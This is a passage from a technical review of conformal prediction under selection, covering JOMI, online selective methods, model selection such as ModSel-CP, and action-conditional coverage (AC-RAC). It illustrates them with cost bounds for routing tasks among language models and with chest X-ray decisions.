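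However, JOMI recalibrates the bound for a choice that the router has already made. In the earlier table, the small model had a bound of 7 cents and the medium model had one of 14. If the small model's corrected bound is 15 cents, switching to the medium model would be a new selection based on that corrected bound, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. A later section describes prediction sets that remain valid for the action chosen using them.

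### House prices, drugs and hospital stays

*Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed calibrating intervals on the calibration cases that pass the same cutoff as the selected ones. In its application to house prices, ordinary 90% intervals covered 61.51% of the selected houses, while intervals calibrated this way covered 91.43%.

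They also ran simulations with 200 training, 200 calibration and 200 test cases, and selected the 60 test cases with the lowest predictions. The outcomes followed either a linear model with uneven noise or a nonlinear model with constant noise. Their comparison includes a conformal version of Benjamini and Yekutieli's adjustment, which keeps all the calibration cases but raises the confidence level, here from 90% to 97%. The table gives averages over 1,000 repetitions at a nominal miss rate of 10%.

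| Method | Misses, linear | Length, linear | Misses, nonlinear | Length, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals | 15.26% | 9.91 | 17.71% | 4.72 |
| Adjusted confidence level | 4.90% | 15.10 | 6.98% | 6.54 |
| Calibration on selected cases | 9.73% | 12.09 | 9.80% | 5.95 |

The adjustment allows for the worst case, in which the rule selects every case whose interval misses. Its intervals are therefore about 25% longer than necessary in the linear setting and 10% longer in the nonlinear one. In the normal example with one model and the lowest tenth of bounds, the adjustment would give a margin of 3.64, close to the 3.56 above, because the rule selects most of the tasks with very large residuals. The gain from calibrating on selected cases therefore depends on how strongly selection is correlated with errors.

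Bao and colleagues prove exact guarantees for fixed cutoffs, for quantiles of the combined calibration and test predictions, and for the top K test cases. When the cutoff depends on calibration outcomes, as in conformal selection, they prove only an approximate guarantee under further assumptions. Their intervals were sometimes too wide in that setting. After conformal selection on the linear data, the intervals missed the true outcome in 5.45% of cases instead of 10%, although part of the gap may come from repetitions that selected no cases, which count as a miss rate of zero.

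JOMI gives the same prediction sets as Bao and colleagues' method for top-K selection, and it also has an exact guarantee for conformal selection. Jin and Ren compared the two methods on HIV compounds that conformal selection had picked. JOMI usually produced smaller sets, and Bao and colleagues' method appeared overly conservative.

Jin and Ren ran most of their drug experiments on the full HIV collection of 41,127 compounds. They trained a small neural network on a fifth of the compounds and split the rest at random into calibration and test halves, with 1,000 runs in all. They then selected between 20 and 15,000 compounds with the highest or lowest predicted activity. As described earlier, ordinary sets covered some selections too often and others too rarely. In an extreme case, with a nominal miss rate of 80%, the ordinary method gave an empty set to every compound selected for low predicted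 activity. It therefore missed all of them, but it covered enough of the other compounds for the overall rate to be correct. JOMI corrected both kinds of error, and its sets were smaller where the ordinary sets had covered too often.

In another experiment, a solver chose pairs of drugs and disease targets to maximize total predicted activity, relative to a threshold for each target, while keeping total development costs under 200 units. The dataset has no development costs, so Jin and Ren generated them from a formula. Whether a pair is chosen depends on all the other candidates, so no simple cutoff describes the selection, but the swap still works because it only requires running the solver again. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary intervals missed the true value much more often than stated, while JOMI's longer intervals missed it at the stated rate.

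On the intensive-care data, JOMI restored the stated coverage across 500 random splits, both for patients whose upper bound was under six days and for those with short intervals. At high nominal miss rates, its prediction sets sometimes consisted of several separate pieces. A developer who needs a single limit would have to use the top of the highest piece, which may be higher than necessary.

In all these experiments, random splits made the calibration and test cases exchangeable. The results are good evidence that the repair works when its assumptions hold, but not of how often they hold for a policy in use.

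### Misses per selected case and misses per batch

Bao and colleagues aim to control the false coverage rate, whereas Jin and Ren mainly aim for selection-conditional coverage. A method can achieve the first without the second, most obviously when there is only one new case. Jin and Ren point out that any set with ordinary marginal coverage then keeps the false coverage rate at or below α, because an unselected case counts as zero. Controlling the rate then does not protect against selection.

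With several new cases, selection-conditional coverage can hold while the false coverage rate is too high. Jin and Ren show this with a counterexample, given here with convenient numbers, that has two new cases. On 80% of occasions the rule selects both, and both sets cover. On another 10% it selects only the first case, on the last 10% it selects only the second, and the selected case's set always misses. Each case is selected on 90% of occasions and missed on 10%, so its miss rate given selection is about 11%. But the false coverage rate is 20%, because every reported set is wrong on 20% of occasions.

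The difference arises because the false coverage rate gives each batch the same weight, whether it contains one selected case or a hundred, while selection-conditional coverage effectively weights each batch by its number of selected cases. Selection-conditional coverage seems more useful for a developer who pays per call, because the bill depends on the total number of overruns. Both guarantees hold together if the number of selected cases is fixed, as in top-K selection. For other rules, JOMI can also condition on how many cases the rule selected, which is enough to control the false coverage rate. This makes the reference set smaller, because a swap then counts only if it leaves that number unchanged.

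### Tasks that arrive one at a time

The methods so far assume that the whole batch is available before selection. A router usually receives one task at a time and must decide before the next one arrives.

Asaf Weinstein and Aaditya Ramdas addressed this setting in 2020 with LORD-CI, which controls the false coverage rate over a sequence of decisions. It adjusts the confidence level of each new interval instead of choosing calibration cases. The rule for selecting a case may depend on that case's own interval and on earlier selections, but not on later cases. They designed LORD-CI for confidence intervals and noted that it could also work with conformal prediction. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025) found that this is true in a restricted setting but not straightforward to extend further.

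Applying today's selection rule to all past tasks and calibrating on those it would select can bias the bound, because the rule may depend on the past tasks but doesn't depend on today's. Suppose the developer asks for a cost bound today only if the router called the small model on at least 16 of the last 20 tasks. When this condition holds, the recent tasks were probably easier than usual, but today's task is as hard as usual on average. The residuals from the recent tasks are then too small, so the bound is too low.

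CAP, a method from a separate 2024 paper by Bao and others, was meant to prevent this. It keeps a past task only if today's rule would select that task and the rule in force when the task arrived would make the same decision about today's task as it made about the past one. Exchanging the two tasks then leaves every selection unchanged. Bao and others claimed selection-conditional coverage for CAP, but Sale and Ramdas show that the claim is false.

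The flaw is that swapping two tasks can change which other tasks pass the tests. Whether a third task belongs to the calibration set depends on how the rule from its own day would treat today's task, so the set might have had different members if a different task had arrived today. The ranking argument requires a group that stays the same whichever of its members is the new one, and CAP doesn't provide one.

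Sale and Ramdas propose a stricter test, called EXPRESS. A past task counts only if today's rule would select it and every earlier rule would have given the same decision for it as for today's task. Every rule so far then gives the same decision for all tasks in the group, so swapping them leaves the group unchanged. This restores selection-conditional coverage and also controls the false coverage rate, but few past tasks may meet all these conditions.

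They tested the methods on a rule much like the one in the example above. Each run began with 10 cases whose outcomes were known, and 20 more then arrived one by one. The target miss rate was 40%. Averaged over a million runs, CAP's strategy missed more often than that, and so did calibrating on all past cases or on all the past cases that today's rule would select. EXPRESS met the target exactly, but 17.71% of its intervals were infinite.

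Sale and Ramdas suggest two ways to reduce that number. One compares only the decisions of the last k rules and uses only the last k online cases along with the initial ones. The other builds two intervals, one with EXPRESS and one from the initial cases alone, divides the allowed miss rate between them, and reports their overlap. Calibrating on the initial cases alone is also valid as long as the selection rules don't depend on them, but the developer then gains nothing from new bills. The simulation is small and its target of 40% is far from what a developer would want, so it shows that the older strategies can fail, but not how badly they fail in practice.

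These results all concern rules that depend on past selections, not past outcomes. They don't cover the router of Qin and colleagues, because it chooses more conservatively on cost when recent bills have been higher than planned.

### Policies that change which cases arise

A policy selects among the cases it is given, but its actions can also change which cases come up. When a coding agent asks a cheap model to repair its code, its next decision is about the code that model produced. If it had called the expensive model, the next decision would have been about different code, or there might have been none to make. People's reactions to a policy can also change the cases. A team that notices the router handles short fixes cheaply may send fewer of them to human programmers, which changes the mix of tasks the router receives.

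JOMI's swap requires that a calibration case and a new case could have traded places with everything else unchanged. This assumption fails if the calibration cases arose under a different policy, or if current actions affect later cases. Filtering the calibration cases by the new selection rule doesn't help, because those that pass may still differ from the new cases in cost.

One alternative drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the policy as results come in. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must succeed on a target share φ of tasks at low cost. Its example is a ride-sharing platform deciding which drivers to ask about each request. Asking more drivers makes a match more likely but bothers more people. The platform learns whether the request found a driver and what the chosen option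 cost, but not what would have happened with another set of drivers. The developer with several models likewise sees results only for the chosen option.

The method keeps a number λ, which says how much cost one success is worth. For each task it picks the option with the lowest estimated cost minus λ times the estimated chance of success, using optimistic estimates for options that it has rarely tried. It then observes Y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and updates

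λ ← λ + η × (φ − Y),

where η is a small step size. With a target of 95%, a failure raises λ by 0.95η and a success lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 successes cancel one failure. When λ reaches an upper limit Λ, the method takes an option that always succeeds at the maximum cost, such as asking every driver. When λ falls to zero or below, it does nothing, which costs nothing and always fails.

These two extreme options keep λ between −η and Λ + η. Since λ is a running total of shortfalls and surpluses, the success rate over T tasks differs from φ by at most about Λ / (ηT). This holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that reacts to the policy. Earlier algorithms for similar problems reset λ to its limit whenever it went past, which erased failures from the total before the algorithms had compensated for them.

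The guarantee becomes useful only after many tasks. Gollapudi and colleagues' analysis of costs sets Λ to the maximum cost divided by 1 − φ, which is 20 for a target of 95% and a maximum cost of 1. With a step size of 1/√T, the success rate could be as much as 20 percentage points from its target after 10,000 tasks, and 2 points after a million. For the developer's 500 tasks a month, the limit is almost uninformative, although the actual rate may be much closer to the target.

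The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks. A policy that asks every driver on 95% of requests and nobody on the rest would meet it. To rule out such waste, Gollapudi and colleagues prove that when tasks are independent draws from one source, the method's average cost approaches that of the best policy with the required success rate. Neither result limits the chance of failure on a particular task, which a cost bound is supposed to do.

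## Choosing the predictor with the tightest bounds

So far the developer has had one cost predictor for each language model. They may well have several, trained with different algorithms or settings, and will want to keep the one with the tightest bounds, since loose bounds rule out calls that would have been within budget. But choosing a predictor this way favors bounds that are too tight by chance, just as selecting a case or an action does.

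### Using the calibration data twice

In an earlier example with ten identical models, picking the smallest margin raised the miss rate from 5% to about 9%. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, attribute this kind of increase to the fact that the old cases influence the choice of predictor and the new case does not. The old cases' residuals set the margins that the developer compares. The predictor is therefore chosen partly because it happened to fit the old cases, so its residual on the new case is more likely to rank near the top.

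Liang and colleagues quote a limit on the loss from earlier work by Yang and Kuchibhotla. With K predictors, n independent calibration cases and a nominal miss rate of α, coverage falls below 1 − α by at most

(√(½ ln 2K) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n) / √n.

The number of predictors has little effect on the limit, which depends on it only through the square root of a logarithm. For α = 10% and 100 calibration cases, the limit is 10.8 percentage points with two predictors, 19.7 with 200 and 22.5 with 1,600. The number of calibration cases has a larger effect. With 200 predictors, increasing it from 100 to 10,000 lowers the limit from 19.7 points to 2.1.

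The developer could crudely correct for this by subtracting the limit from α in advance, but the limit is so conservative that this is often useless. At α = 10% with 100 calibration cases, the adjusted intervals are infinite even for two predictors. For a 5% cost bound and three predictors, the developer would need more than 650 calibration cases to get a finite bound.

### Splitting the data or including the new case

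Another remedy, similar to cross-fitting, is to choose the predictor with one half of the calibration data and set its margin with the other. The usual guarantee then holds, but each step uses less data.

Liang and colleagues avoid the split by including the new case when choosing the predictor. Its outcome is unknown, so their method, ModSel-CP, tries every possible value. For each value, it adds the new case to the calibration data as if that value were true, picks the predictor with the tightest intervals on all n + 1 cases, and keeps the value if the new case's residual is within that predictor's margin. When the method tries the true value, it treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the ranking argument holds again. The guarantee requires only exchangeability and doesn't weaken as the number of predictors grows.

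Trying every value sounds expensive, but one new case can move a predictor's margin by at most one rank. This gives a shortcut, shown here for a cost bound with 99 calibration cases:

1. Find the predictor with the smallest 95th residual. Suppose this is predictor A, with 6 cents.
2. List every other predictor whose 94th residual is no larger than that. Predictor B has a 95th residual of 6.2 cents and a 94th of 5.8, so it is on the list. It could have won if the new case had been part of the data.
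3. Add 6 cents to the prediction of each listed predictor and of A, and take the highest sum. If A predicts 8 cents for the new task and B predicts 9, the bound is 15 cents instead of A's 14.

The correction therefore loosens the bound only slightly when the close contenders make similar predictions, and much more when their predictions differ. For two-sided intervals, the result is the union of the contenders' intervals, which may have gaps.

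In one set of simulations, the outcome depended slightly on each of 300 features, and each predictor was given a random tenth of them, so all the predictors were about equally good. The table gives coverage over 5,000 repetitions at a target of 90%, with average width relative to the best single predictor in parentheses.

| Predictors | Calibration cases | No correction | Split in half | ModSel-CP |
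|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 88.3% (0.97) | 89.4% (1.02) | 89.6% (1.01) |
| 200 | 100 | 82.9% (0.86) | 90.2% (1.04) | 90.4% (1.03) |
| 1,600 | 100 | 81.5% (0.82) | 89.9% (1.05) | 89.9% (1.03) |
| 200 | 50 | 80.0% (0.80) | 91.9% (1.14) | 89.7% (1.02) |
| 200 | 600 | 87.9% (0.96) | 90.8% (1.03) | 90.4% (1.02) |

With 200 predictors and 100 cases, the uncorrected intervals are 14% narrower than those of the best predictor. The chosen predictor is one of the 200 and can't be better than the best of them, so the apparent gain comes from margins that are too small by chance. Splitting is a disadvantage mainly when data are scarce. With 50 cases, only 25 are used to set the margin, and rounding up the rank is enough to raise coverage to about 92%.

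The loss was smaller on real protein structure data. Liang and colleagues trained 400 variants of one algorithm on 300 cases, calibrated on 500 others, and repeated the test on 100 random samples.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| ModSel-CP | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Split in half | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Adjusted α | 99.2% | 19.76 |

The best single predictor's intervals had an average width of 14.01. ModSel-CP's intervals are about 5% wider than the uncorrected ones, which seems a small increase in exchange for a guarantee. The 400 variants probably make similar errors, which would limit both the bias and the extra width needed to remove it.

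### A new choice for every task

These methods choose one predictor for all future tasks. A developer may prefer to choose separately for each task, because one predictor may be better on short fixes and another on large changes. More calibration data then no longer removes the bias, as in the earlier example with wrong spread estimates.

Hegazy and colleagues limit how strongly the choice can respond to the widths. Suppose a developer has ten predictors and picks at random among the five with the narrowest intervals for the task. Each predictor then has at most a 20% chance of being picked, twice its chance in a random draw from all ten. The chosen interval therefore misses at most twice as often as one drawn at random from all ten. If each predictor's intervals miss 2.5% of the time, the chosen one misses at most 5% of the time.

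If no predictor's chance of being chosen exceeds c times its chance in a blind draw, a miss rate of α/c for each predictor keeps the chosen interval's miss rate at or below α. With c = 1 the choice ignores the widths, and with c = 10 the developer can always take the narrowest interval, but each predictor then needs a miss rate of 0.5%, the Bonferroni level. For a one-sided bound with normal errors, the margin is 19% larger than the ordinary 95% margin at c = 2 and 57% larger at c = 10. Hegazy and colleagues call a choice stable if it limits the chances in this way. They prove that, for a suitable blind draw, their rule gives the smallest expected width of any stable rule.

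Because this method chooses at random, two developers with the same data could get different intervals. A non-random alternative keeps every outcome for which the intervals containing it have a combined selection probability of at least one half, but it doubles the guaranteed limit on the miss rate.

Choosing a predictor for each task can be worthwhile despite the wider margins. In a toy example, the outcome is the absolute value of x plus noise, and the two predictors are x and −x, so each is accurate on half of the cases. At the same coverage, using either predictor alone gives intervals about 30% wider than choosing between them.

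When exchangeable calibration data are available, a method by Hegazy and colleagues can avoid the worst-case adjustment by splitting the data. It uses the first part to set provisional widths, which determine the predictor chosen for each task. For each case in the second part, it chooses a predictor in the same way and records the rank of the case's residual among all of that predictor's residuals. With 99 cases in the second part, the 95th smallest recorded rank replaces the usual rank of 95. If the choice favors intervals that are too narrow, the recorded ranks are high, and the new rank might be 98.

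The experiments compared the methods at 90% coverage on synthetic data and on three real datasets about abalone, house prices and bicycle rentals. Each predictor was first trained on one part of the feature space, which favors choosing case by case. The stable choices had coverage above 90%, while the recalibrated method and ModSel-CP were close to 90%. The recalibrated method had the shortest intervals on average. When the predictors were instead trained on all parts of the space, the stable choices gave wider intervals than choosing one predictor for all cases. The recalibrated method remained competitive on the real data but was slightly worse on the synthetic data.

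Another experiment used sequences of electricity prices and ten forecasters that switched methods every 50 steps. An existing method that weighted forecasters only by their past widths had an average width of 0.69 and missed 9.4% of the time. Weighting them by their current widths too reduced the average width to 0.32, with a miss rate of 9.6%. On a simulated series, the improvement was about 4%, much less than the variation between runs.

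*Localized conformal model selection* (Wang and Wang, 2026) also chooses a predictor separately for each case, but without randomness or a second split. Its intervals give more weight to residuals from similar past cases. The method treats each calibration case as the new case, finds its narrowest interval, and checks whether that interval covers the known outcome. It then sets a common confidence level at which these narrowest intervals cover often enough. The new case's unknown outcome can affect which interval is narrowest, so the method considers every predictor that could be selected and allows for a range of confidence levels. The final set is the union of the narrowest intervals at those levels and has the usual marginal coverage.

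In simulations with a curve that oscillates faster in some places than in others, Wang and Wang combined five predictors with different amounts of smoothing. Their intervals were 30% to 32% shorter than those of the best single predictor when the noise was low, and 8% to 9% shorter when its standard deviation was three times as large. In another simulation, the intervals were 18% to 22% shorter with low noise, but ranged from 2% shorter to 5% longer with more noise. Choosing a predictor for each case helps little when most of the interval width comes from noise that no predictor can remove.

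### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

Lowering the confidence level until enough calls fit the budget also invalidates the usual coverage guarantee. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* solves this by guaranteeing coverage at all confidence levels simultaneously. It builds a band around the observed distribution of calibration scores that contains the whole true distribution with probability 1 − δ. The developer can then choose any level after seeing the bounds, and the stated coverage is correct as long as the band contains the true distribution.

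The simplest band subtracts √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) from the observed share of scores below each threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, this is 3.9 percentage points. The ordinary 95% bound uses the 951st smallest residual, but with this band the developer can claim only 91.2% coverage for it. To claim 95%, they must use the 989th. With fewer than about 600 cases, this band gives no finite 95% bound. A more complicated band is narrower near the extremes of the distribution, where cost bounds usually lie. Unlike ordinary marginal coverage, the guarantee is that at least 90% of calibration sets give bounds with the claimed coverage, whichever level the developer picks.

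### Choosing under a coverage constraint

A developer might monitor several ways of producing bounds, discard those shown to miss too often, and use the tightest of the rest. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, warn that a method isn't necessarily reliable just because it hasn't been shown to miss too often. A method that misses slightly too often and has narrow intervals is likely to pass the screening and then be chosen for its narrow intervals.

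The procedure computes a confidence interval for each method's average miss rate so far, and all the intervals hold at all times with probability 1 − δ. It certifies a method if the whole interval is at or below the allowed rate and rules it out if the whole interval is above. It then reports every method it hasn't ruled out whose predicted bounds are no wider than those of the narrowest certified method. With probability at least 1 − δ, this list always includes the method with the narrowest bounds among those that meet the constraint, even if the data change over time or the developer stops when the results look favorable.

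Li and Zhu state that being on the list does not guarantee that a method meets the miss-rate constraint or that its intervals keep their coverage after selection. They also prove that any procedure that rarely certifies methods with miss rates above the allowed 5% must also rarely certify a method at exactly 5%, because its data look almost the same as those of a method that misses slightly more often. For miss rates just below the limit, the number of cases needed for certification grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. Developers can create a gap by allowing, say, 6% misses for bounds with a nominal rate of 5%.

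In 1,000 simulated runs of 3,000 steps each, with six methods, the best method had exactly the allowed miss rate of 5%. It stayed on the list throughout every run, but the procedure certified it in only 0.1% of runs. Halfway through, the confidence intervals still extended about 2.3 percentage points to either side, nearly half the allowed rate.

### Certifying the best option found

A developer tuning a system tests one configuration at a time and wants to stop once the best one found is close to the best possible. To certify this, they need a lower bound on that configuration's true score and an upper bound on the score of every configuration, including the untested ones. The upper bound usually comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function's values between tested points, with an uncertainty band. The band depends on the model's parameters, such as how quickly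 the function can vary. If the developer fits these parameters to the test results but treats them as if they had been fixed in advance, the upper bound can be too low.

Tavory and Cohen (2026), in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates*, require the developer to list the candidate models before the search. Each candidate must set an upper limit on the next test result before the result is known. Each candidate also has a score that starts at 1, rises when a result exceeds its limit and falls otherwise. For example, if a valid candidate's limit fails at most 5% of the time, the score could be multiplied by 5.75 after a failure and by 0.75 after a success. The average multiplier for a valid candidate is then at most 0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 1, so its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method removes any candidate whose score reaches 20.

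The certificate uses the highest upper bound among the surviving candidates. This bound is safe if at least one survivor is valid, whereas the lowest bound might come from an invalid candidate that survived by luck. The guaranteed limit on false certificates is the same for any number of candidates, provided at least one is valid.

In 512 simulated searches over three settings, Tavory and Cohen compared this method with fitting and then certifying. They used functions whose true optimum they knew.

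| Method | Correct certificate | False certificate | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, then certify | 26.7% | 18.3% | 55.0% |
| Delete failed candidates, use the highest bound | 28.0% | 9.1% | 62.9% |

The new method halves the rate of false certificates without losing correct ones, but about a quarter of the certificates it issues are still false.

The main practical limit is the number of settings. To rule out a better configuration, the tests must come close to every part of the search space. If ten evenly spaced tests are enough for one setting, three settings need about 1,000 and six need a million. With only tens or hundreds of tests, a valid method will usually produce no certificate for more than a few settings unless the developer assumes a simpler structure. Without a smoothness assumption, no finite number of tests is enough, because a much better configuration could always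 lie between the tested ones.

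## Coverage for the action that the prediction sets recommend

JOMI's guarantee no longer holds if the developer switches to another model after seeing the corrected bound. Between 2021 and 2026, researchers worked on predictions that stay reliable for the action they recommend.

### Forecasts that are right on average for each action

The earliest of these papers, *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021), concerns predicted probabilities instead of bounds. In its example, a company gives hospitals the predicted probability of each skin disease for each patient, and the hospital picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Even if the predicted probabilities are right on average over all patients, they can be too low for the patients whom the hospital decides not to treat.

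Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a predicted cancer risk of at least 20%. Among the untreated patients, the average predicted risk is 5%, but 8% have cancer. The hospital therefore expects 50 missed cancers per 1,000 untreated patients, but the actual number is 80. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues define, prevents this error. It requires the average forecast to match how often each outcome occurs among the cases where the decision maker takes a given action. The average loss that the hospital computes from its forecasts then equals its true average loss.

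One repair is to add 3 percentage points to every untreated patient's forecast. This moves a patient at 18% to 21%, so that patient now gets treatment, and the hospital has to check the changed groups again. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm repeats this correction. In each round, it finds the decision problem in which the forecasts are furthest off and shifts the forecasts in each action's group by their average error. Each round makes the forecasts more accurate overall, so the process has to end. The resulting forecasts protect every decision maker with up to K actions, and the company doesn't need to know their losses.

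The amount of data needed for decision calibration grows moderately with the number of actions and diseases. Full calibration, which requires the right frequencies among all patients who received the same list of probabilities, can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of diseases. But *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues replace the exact search with an approximate one.

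They tested the algorithm on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with a classifier that was about 90% accurate. For a hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, the true loss was generally much greater than the forecasts implied before recalibration, and the two almost matched afterwards. With three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, about five rounds of the algorithm were enough to shrink the gap between true and forecast loss, and the decisions improved slightly. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories. In 2023, Noarov and others extended this work to predictions for sequences of decisions.

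Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee applies to the average over patients, not to each patient. It also doesn't limit how often a loss is large. A forecast can correctly predict the average cost of each model's calls even if one bill in five exceeds the budget. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, explains that someone who wants the highest average utility needs calibrated probabilities, while someone who wants a utility they can count on with, say, 95% probability can use a prediction set.

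### The action with the best worst case

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) study that second goal when the action doesn't change the outcome. For example, a patient's diagnosis is the same whatever the doctor does next. A model gives the doctor a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one in at least 95% of cases. The doctor finds the lowest utility each action could have across the diagnoses in the set, then takes the action whose lowest utility is highest.

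Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, apply the rule to chest X-rays with the following utilities, which ChatGPT generated:

| True diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

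If the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19, the worst-case utilities of the four actions are 0, 3, 3 and 7. The doctor orders more testing and can count on a utility of at least 7. If the set contains only COVID-19, the doctor chooses quarantine, which has a worst-case utility of 10.

A patient can get less than the promised utility only when the true diagnosis is outside the prediction set, because the promised utility is the worst case over the diagnoses in the set. So at least 95% of patients get the promised utility or more. Ordinary marginal coverage is enough because each patient has only one set, and whether it contains the true diagnosis doesn't depend on which action the doctor chooses. With a separate cost bound for each of K models, by contrast, the miss rate could reach K × α.

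Kiyani and colleagues also prove that no other rule does better in the worst case if coverage is all that the doctor knows and the miss rate is below 50%. They show that the best prediction sets let the doctor achieve as high an average promise as any policy could, even with full knowledge of the probabilities.

Their method for designing the sets, called RAC (risk-averse calibration), allows more misses where they gain the most utility. For a patient with a 93% chance of being normal, a set containing only "normal" leads the doctor to take no action, with a promised utility of 10, whereas a set containing all four diagnoses leads to more testing and a promised utility of 4. If half of the patients are like this one and get the small set, while the others get all four diagnoses, the overall miss rate is 3.5%, which is below 5%, but every miss is a sick patient whom the doctor sent home.

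### One threshold for each action

Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for action-conditional coverage. Among the patients for whom the rule recommends a given action, including no action, the set should contain the true diagnosis at least 95% of the time.

The doctor could calibrate each group separately if the groups were known in advance, but here the sets determine the actions, and the actions define the groups. If the doctor enlarges some of the sets in the "no action" group to reduce its misses, the rule recommends more testing for those patients, and they leave the group. This changes the members and miss rates of both groups.

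Zhu and colleagues' method, AC-RAC, deals with this by giving each action a a number λ_a, which works like a price on missing coverage. For a patient with features x, the model estimates θ(x, t), the highest utility that any action can promise with probability t. The method picks the t that maximizes

θ(x, t) + λ_a × (t − (1 − α)),

where a is the action that makes the promise.

For the patient with a 93% chance of being normal, "no action" has a promised value of 10. That value holds with 93% probability, 2 points below the 95% target, so "no action" scores 10 − 0.02 × λ_a. "More testing" has a promised value of 4 that is certain to hold, and it scores 4 if its own λ is zero. Once the λ for "no action" exceeds 300, the patient gets more testing instead. A patient with a 99% chance of being normal still gets "no action", because 99% is above the target and a higher λ therefore raises that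 score.

Calibration starts with every λ at zero and computes the set and action for each past patient. It then raises the λ of actions whose sets miss too often, lowers the others, recomputes the sets and actions, and repeats this for hundreds of steps. Within an action's group, a possible diagnosis belongs to the set exactly when its score is at most λ_a. The calibration also includes the new patient. Like ModSel-CP, the method tries every possible diagnosis for that patient and keeps each one that falls inside the set it produces when tried.

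With n calibration cases, Zhu and colleagues' theorem puts the coverage for each action a between 1 − α and

1 − α + (number of actions) / ((n + 1) × P(a)),

where P(a) is how often the rule recommends the action. The upper limit also assumes independent cases and no ties. For the X-rays, with four actions and about 2,100 calibration images, the second term is 0.2 percentage points for more testing, which the method recommends in 91% of cases. For quarantine, at 2.7% of cases, it is about 7 points, which takes the upper limit past 100%. The theorem therefore allows the sets for a rare action to be too cautious, but it doesn't allow them to miss too often.

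AC-RAC may not find the best policy that is safe for each action. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a choice between a specialized action that is ideal for a few easy cases but bad for the rest, and a default that is fairly good for all cases. A policy that doesn't use prediction sets could take the specialized action only on the easy cases. AC-RAC needs valid coverage on all the cases where its sets recommend that action, and borderline cases may force it to enlarge the sets or fall back on the default.

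### Chest X-rays and film recommendations

In the X-ray experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%, with a nominal miss rate of 5%. They compared AC-RAC with RAC and with two standard nonconformity scores, all using the best-worst-case rule. They also tested a policy that recalibrates the forecasts with the method of Noarov and others and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The table gives the share of test cases in which each method chose each action, and the average number of diagnoses in its prediction sets.

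| Method | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More testing | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-RAC | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% | 3.373 |
| RAC | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% | 3.252 |
| Standard score 1 | 4.72% | 0.14% | 0% | 95.13% | 2.468 |
| Standard score 2 | 12.45% | 0.52% | 0% | 87.03% | 2.419 |
| Calibrated forecasts | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% | none |

AC-RAC was the only method with approximately the stated coverage for every action. The other methods' sets contained the true diagnosis too often for some actions and too rarely for others. Those methods also never chose quarantine, so their miss rate for it can't be measured. With these utilities, the best-worst-case rule recommends quarantine only when COVID-19 is the sole diagnosis in the set. AC-RAC recommended quarantine for 115 of 4,234 test images, and if its coverage held, about 95% of those patients had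 COVID-19.

Critical errors, in which the chosen action leads to a very bad outcome, fell from 3.99% of cases under RAC to 0.35% under AC-RAC. Much of this drop may come from testing more people, because AC-RAC sends 91% of patients for more testing, compared with 68% under RAC, and testing never has a utility below 4. This increase in testing suggests that AC-RAC is more conservative than its set sizes indicate. Zhu and colleagues argue that it isn't much more conservative than RAC, because its average set is only 3.7% larger.

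RAC's reported set size is also inconsistent with its actions. Every action except more testing requires a set with a single diagnosis. RAC took such actions in 31.6% of cases, so its average set size could be at most 3.05, but the reported average is 3.252. The two figures may come from different runs, but the inconsistency makes the 3.7% less certain.

Zhu and colleagues also reduced one action's share of the calibration data from 5.3% to 0.1%. The method's coverage for that action stayed at about 93%, compared with 87% for RAC. This is 2 points below the 95% target that the theorem guarantees. An action with a 5% share has only about 220 test images, so chance could explain some of the shortfall. The proof also has a weak point. It groups cases by the action that the thresholds for the true diagnosis recommend, but the doctor doesn't know the true diagnosis. The final set combines the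 thresholds for all four diagnoses and may recommend a different action, though this should be rare with 2,100 calibration images.

When Zhu and colleagues enlarged the list of actions to as many as ten, AC-RAC's critical error rate stayed between 0.21% and 0.35%, while RAC's ranged from 3.35% to 4.70%.

The film experiment uses ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film is its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it is 0. The rule therefore recommends a film if every rating in its set is above 3, and does not recommend it if any rating in the set is below 3. AC-RAC kept its miss rate at or below the stated level for both actions, and no other method did. AC-RAC's average utility was within 5% of RAC's.

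### When the action changes the outcome

The diagnosis doesn't depend on the treatment, but the charge for a task depends on which model the router calls. Zheng and Jin extend the theory to this case, in which each action needs its own prediction set. They distinguish three guarantees:

- Per-action coverage: each model's bound holds on 95% of all tasks.
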